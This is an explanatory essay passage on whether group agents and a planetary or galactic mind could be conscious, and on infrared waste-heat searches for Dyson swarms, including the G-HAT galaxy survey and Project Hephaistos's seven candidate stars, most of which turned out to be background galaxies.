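List separates awareness from experience. A system is aware of something if it has the information and can use and report it, so the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation. List also holds that a university is literally asleep when its offices are closed for the vacation, its email servers send automatic replies, and only an emergency such as a scandal would wake it. Neither state requires the institution to feel anything.

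List and the philosopher Philip Pettit define a group agent similarly. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A company or a court can form an agent, but the shoppers in a supermarket don't. Two people who carry a piano downstairs act together without creating a third agent, because their own intentions are enough to explain what happens. List accepts group agents mainly because some of the best theories in economics and other social sciences treat firms and similar bodies as agents.

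The definition doesn't mention experience, and a robot could meet it. Schneider's AI global brain would also meet it if it set its own goals and acted on them, though she makes no claim about whether it would be conscious. List tentatively concludes that groups can be agents while having little or no experience. This conclusion depends at least on IIT's claim that a high level of consciousness requires a high Φ.

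If List is right, an oil company can be responsible for a spill without having interests that matter for their own sake, and it should have only the rights that serve individuals. The same would apply to a planetary agent that felt nothing. People could shut it down without wronging it, though they might harm those who depended on it. If it were conscious, its own welfare would count too.

### What would count as evidence of a conscious planet

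Under Schwitzgebel's broad materialism, observers could look for evidence of consciousness in the planet's behavior. They would want to see it monitor itself, pursue goals flexibly and respond to threats as a unit, at least as well as a rabbit does. A few treaties fall short of that, but a network that managed the climate, food and disease together, and changed its plans when they failed, would come much closer.

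To argue from global workspace theory that a vast network is conscious, researchers would need evidence of a shared channel with limited capacity, for which items from many specialised systems compete. The winning item would have to become available across the network and change what most of those systems did next. Researchers could test this by introducing a signal in one region and tracing whether it spread to the rest.

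Under integrated information theory (IIT), the planet's behaviour would prove nothing about whether it was conscious, even if it described its feelings. Researchers would need a map of its physical connections, and would have to show that the whole was more integrated than anything that overlapped with it, including every human brain in the network. Exact calculations are currently feasible only for systems of up to about a dozen units, so in practice researchers could only look for a promising design, such as simple units with dense connections running in both directions.

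Block and the philosopher John Searle think experience may depend on something about biology. On their view, researchers would have to discover which feature of neurons produces experience and then find the same feature in the network. Neither philosopher has identified that feature, so nobody could yet carry out this test.

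## What astronomical searches have found

A mind the size of a solar system or a galaxy could avoid sending radio messages, but hiding its heat would be much harder, because heat can leave it in space only as radiation. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) uses an energy budget in which a civilisation must, over the long run, give off as much energy as it takes in, most naturally as mid-infrared light. Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this glow in 1960.

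A complete swarm around a star like the Sun, at the Earth's distance, would receive 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre, so its outer surface would have to radiate the same amount per square metre.

1. A perfect radiator emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, so T = (1,361 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ = 394 kelvins, or about 121°C.
2. The peak wavelength in micrometres is 2,898 / T, which gives 7.4.

The Sun's own light peaks at 0.5 micrometres, so a distant astronomer would see an infrared source with the same total power instead of an ordinary star. At four times the distance from the star, the swarm's temperature would halve to 197 kelvins and the peak would move to 14.7 micrometres. Both swarms would show up well in data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres.

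Dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat, and a standard model of a partial swarm has exactly the same spectrum as a thin disk of dust. Waste-heat searches are therefore much better at ruling out large swarms than at proving that one exists.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that a spacefaring species would settle its whole galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If he was right, most galaxies should be either empty or fully settled. Griffith, Wright and colleagues looked for fully settled galaxies in the Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies (G-HAT) survey, reported in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015). They add that travelling between stars looks easier than building a swarm of solar collectors around one. Humanity's solar panels would have to cover about 10¹⁷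 times more area to enclose the Sun, while its most distant probes would have to travel only a few thousand times farther to reach the distance of the nearest star.

WISE could make out the shapes of about 100,000 galaxies, compared with 163 in the only earlier published search. The team picked out the reddest and calculated what share of their starlight would have to emerge as waste heat if old stars and alien machinery were their only sources of light. No galaxy exceeded 85 per cent. Fifty exceeded 50 per cent, and the team thinks these are natural galaxies in which many new stars are heating dust. The calculation attributes the dust's heat to machinery, so the true share of waste heat must be lower.

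A search that finds nothing still limits how common such civilisations can be. If a fraction f of galaxies had one, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be about e^(−fN), which drops to 5 per cent when fN is 3. So, with 95 per cent confidence, f is at most 3/N, or 3 in 100,000 for a search of 100,000 galaxies. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the same rule for its sample.

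This limit applies only to civilisations that turn nearly all of a galaxy's starlight into heat at about 100 to 600 kelvins. The survey would miss one that used a tenth of the starlight in a dusty spiral galaxy. It also constrains civilisations with energy sources other than starlight much less tightly, because they could give off up to 5.7 times as much power as the galaxy's stars without violating the limit.

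*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies emits artificial radio signals with the power of a whole galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) considers civilisations that enclose only dim stars, which are far more common and much longer-lived than bright ones. The bright stars would still shine, so the galaxy would look unusually red instead of dark.

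### Seven candidate stars

Searches for single swarms are limited to the Milky Way. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) compared the brightness of stars within about 1,000 light years with 220,745 models of partial swarms. Each model swarm caught at least a tenth of its star's light and had a temperature between 100 and 700 kelvins.

| Test | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years) | about 5 million |
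| Detected at 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness close to that of a model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or bad data | 5,137 |
| Strong infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

Of the 368 stars the team inspected by eye, 328 had another source blended into the image. The seven final candidates, labelled A to G, were all M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. Dust was a possible explanation, but astronomers had found very few dusty disks around M dwarfs, and none that glowed so strongly around a star with no sign of youth. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, later confirmed that the stars themselves were ordinary.

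Alternatively, some of the heat might have come from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's images are blurred over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a star and a galaxy closer together than that can look like one object. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light really came from the stars' positions. At candidate C, it came from several arcseconds away, almost exactly where a faint galaxy lies. They found no obvious contamination at D, E or F.

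The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper pictures, then observed D and E. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reported a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At D, the star supplied about 80 per cent of the combined light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2 per cent at 15 micrometres, where a swarm should have glowed. A swarm of the right temperature would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it could not have appeared as an object separate from the star.

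| Candidate | Likely source of the extra heat |
|---|---|
| A | probably a galaxy with a feeding black hole, since a radio source lies almost on top of the star |
| B | a background galaxy that also emits radio waves |
| C | a faint background galaxy |
| D, E | background galaxies that the Webb telescope saw directly |
| F | unknown |
| G | a galaxy with a feeding black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star |

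Candidate F has therefore not been ruled out, but it is not promising, because D and E passed the same archival checks and both turned out to be galaxies.

Suazo and colleagues had expected only about two such coincidences. They estimated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind any one star at about 1 in 90,000, and multiplied it by the 200,000 stars with clear infrared detections. Zackrisson and colleagues explain why this estimate was too low. Some of those stars had clear detections only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light, so any of the 5 million stars could have produced a false alarm. That gives about 60 stars with a galaxy close enough to cause confusion. This figure is too high, because the other tests would have removed many of them, but it makes seven coincidences much less surprising.

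An earlier Hephaistos paper used data on more than 100 million stars to set an upper limit on how common partial swarms can be. In the most favourable case, the limit was about 1 star in 100,000, which would still allow up to about a million swarms in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

### What the Dyson Minds workshop would look for

Curtis and colleagues still consider waste heat the most reliable sign of a large mind, and would look for it around the black holes at the centres of galaxies. As an example, they take a black hole of 10 million solar masses whose surrounding gas gives off 10³⁷ watts. A swarm that caught a tenth of this would radiate 10³⁶ watts. At 300 kelvins, that much heat needs a sphere with a radius of:

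√(10³⁶ / (4π × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴)) = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ metres

This is about 0.4 parsecs, or 1.4 light years. (The workshop's report gives 1.3 parsecs, apparently because of a unit conversion error.) The swarm would emit about a tenth as much power as all the stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way, so the 2015 survey could easily have missed it.

A swarm around a black hole could also pass for dust, because the dusty region around a black hole gives off a similar amount of infrared light. The workshop's first recommendation is therefore to calculate what a feeding black hole would look like with part of its light intercepted, for a range of swarm sizes and temperatures. Astronomers could then search existing data from WISE and the Webb telescope for a match. Dust made of silicates and hydrocarbons adds bumps and dips to the spectrum at particular wavelengths, whereas machinery should produce a smoother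 spectrum. Swarms hotter than about 800 kelvins would shine mostly at 2 to 4 micrometres, which wide surveys by the Euclid and Roman space telescopes could detect.

Timing could provide further evidence. Large structures passing in front of the black hole might cause sharp, repeated dips in its X-rays, while drifting gas should cause irregular ones. The workshop suggests checking the Event Horizon Telescope's images of two black holes for shadows of similar structures. A mind that fed stars to its black hole on a schedule might also produce regularly spaced bright knots in the black hole's jet of gas.

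A coherent, engineered mind would probably be easier to recognise than a loose federation, because its signals should be more regular. But regular signals would show at most that something coordinates the swarm, since automatic factories could produce them without thinking.

A mind that wanted to hide could store energy in a black hole's spin or beam its heat away from likely observers, though either would make it somewhat less efficient. Abandoned swarms may also be hard to find, since collisions could grind them to dust. Searches therefore mostly test for swarms that are still maintained, and provide little evidence about minds that have died out.

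### Are such minds rare?

The simplest explanation for the lack of detections is that minds on this scale are rare or impossible. The searches are quite good evidence that minds using most of a galaxy's starlight are rare. They can't show that such minds are impossible, because if one galaxy in ten million had one, a sample of 100,000 galaxies would probably contain none.

These surveys also measure only power, so they would miss a global brain that ran on all the energy humanity uses today, which would add about one part in 20 trillion to the Sun's output. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes a "mundane" explanation in which other civilisations exist but never get far beyond our level of technology. This would allow planetary minds but not galactic ones. Astronomers could test the idea with better telescopes by looking for signs of ordinary technology, such as industrial gases in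 a planet's air.

### Compact and efficient minds

In 2006 Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury argued that advanced civilisations would care more about efficient computing than about territory. Since erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, they expected such civilisations to move to the outskirts of the galaxy, where less starlight would warm their machines.

Cold machines would be harder to find, but a mind that uses a lot of power can't be both cold and compact. A swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would radiate the Sun's whole output at 394 kelvins. To radiate it at 30 kelvins, the swarm would have to be about 170 times as far out. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a civilisation uses the power of a galaxy at 3 kelvins. It can perform 3.5 × 10⁵⁸ operations a second,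 but light takes about 50,000 years to cross its radiator, so most of those operations can't depend on one another.

Astronomers can test the cold, powerful version. A 30-kelvin swarm emits mostly near 100 micrometres, well beyond the range of WISE. Scharf and Witkowski suggest that nested swarms might appear as cool far-infrared sources. The 2026 G-HAT paper cites a search by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who found no completely enclosed, very cold galaxies among about three million. Minds that use little power are nearly impossible to rule out from a distance.

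John Smart's 2012 transcension hypothesis takes compactness much further. He proposed that civilisations keep making their computers smaller, denser and faster until they end up in something like a black hole, out of contact with everyone else. Smart suggested testing two predictions: stray radio signals from young civilisations should stop soon after they begin, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in the older, inner part of the galaxy. Neither can be tested yet because nobody has confirmed life on any planet beyond Earth.

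Compactness and transcension can explain the empty sky only if nearly every civilisation makes the same choice, because a single one that chose to expand could fill its galaxy with visible swarms.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might be asleep. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. The universe cools as it expands, so erasing a bit of information will take less energy later. They calculated that a civilisation that saved its energy until the far future could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it.

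Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this saving doesn't exist. The argument assumes that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by heating the cosmic background. But a computer can instead transfer disorder to matter that is far from its most disordered state, and today's universe is full of such matter. Each bit of remaining order allows one bit to be erased, whatever the temperature of the cosmic background. Waiting doesn't increase the supply of order, so a civilisation has no thermodynamic reason of this kind to sleep.

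The reply removes the main motive for waiting, though a civilisation might have others. A civilisation saving fuel for the far future would lose much of it by letting stars burn, so it should put them out or collect their light, and either would change how its galaxy looked. Surveys can look for such changes, and the many galaxies whose stars shine normally are evidence against this version of the hypothesis. Dormant civilisations with only small stores of fuel would be as hard to find as small, efficient minds.

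### Not enough time

Large minds may not have appeared yet, but slow travel is a poor explanation for the delay. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a civilisation could cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 10 million years, about a thousandth of the age of a galaxy like ours. Even with long stops at each star, it would have had time to spread. The delay would have to come before a civilisation starts to spread, for example because intelligent life usually takes nearly as long to evolve as it did on Earth.

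If civilisations are only now starting to spread, a few galaxies should be partly covered with swarms. Curtis and colleagues cite a model in which the motions of the stars draw an expanding civilisation into a spiral wave that moves toward the centre of its galaxy. Infrared maps of nearby galaxies could reveal such a pattern. Finding one would be strong evidence that galactic minds are possible but late to appear, while a failed search would be only weak evidence against them, because every other civilisation might be as young as ours.
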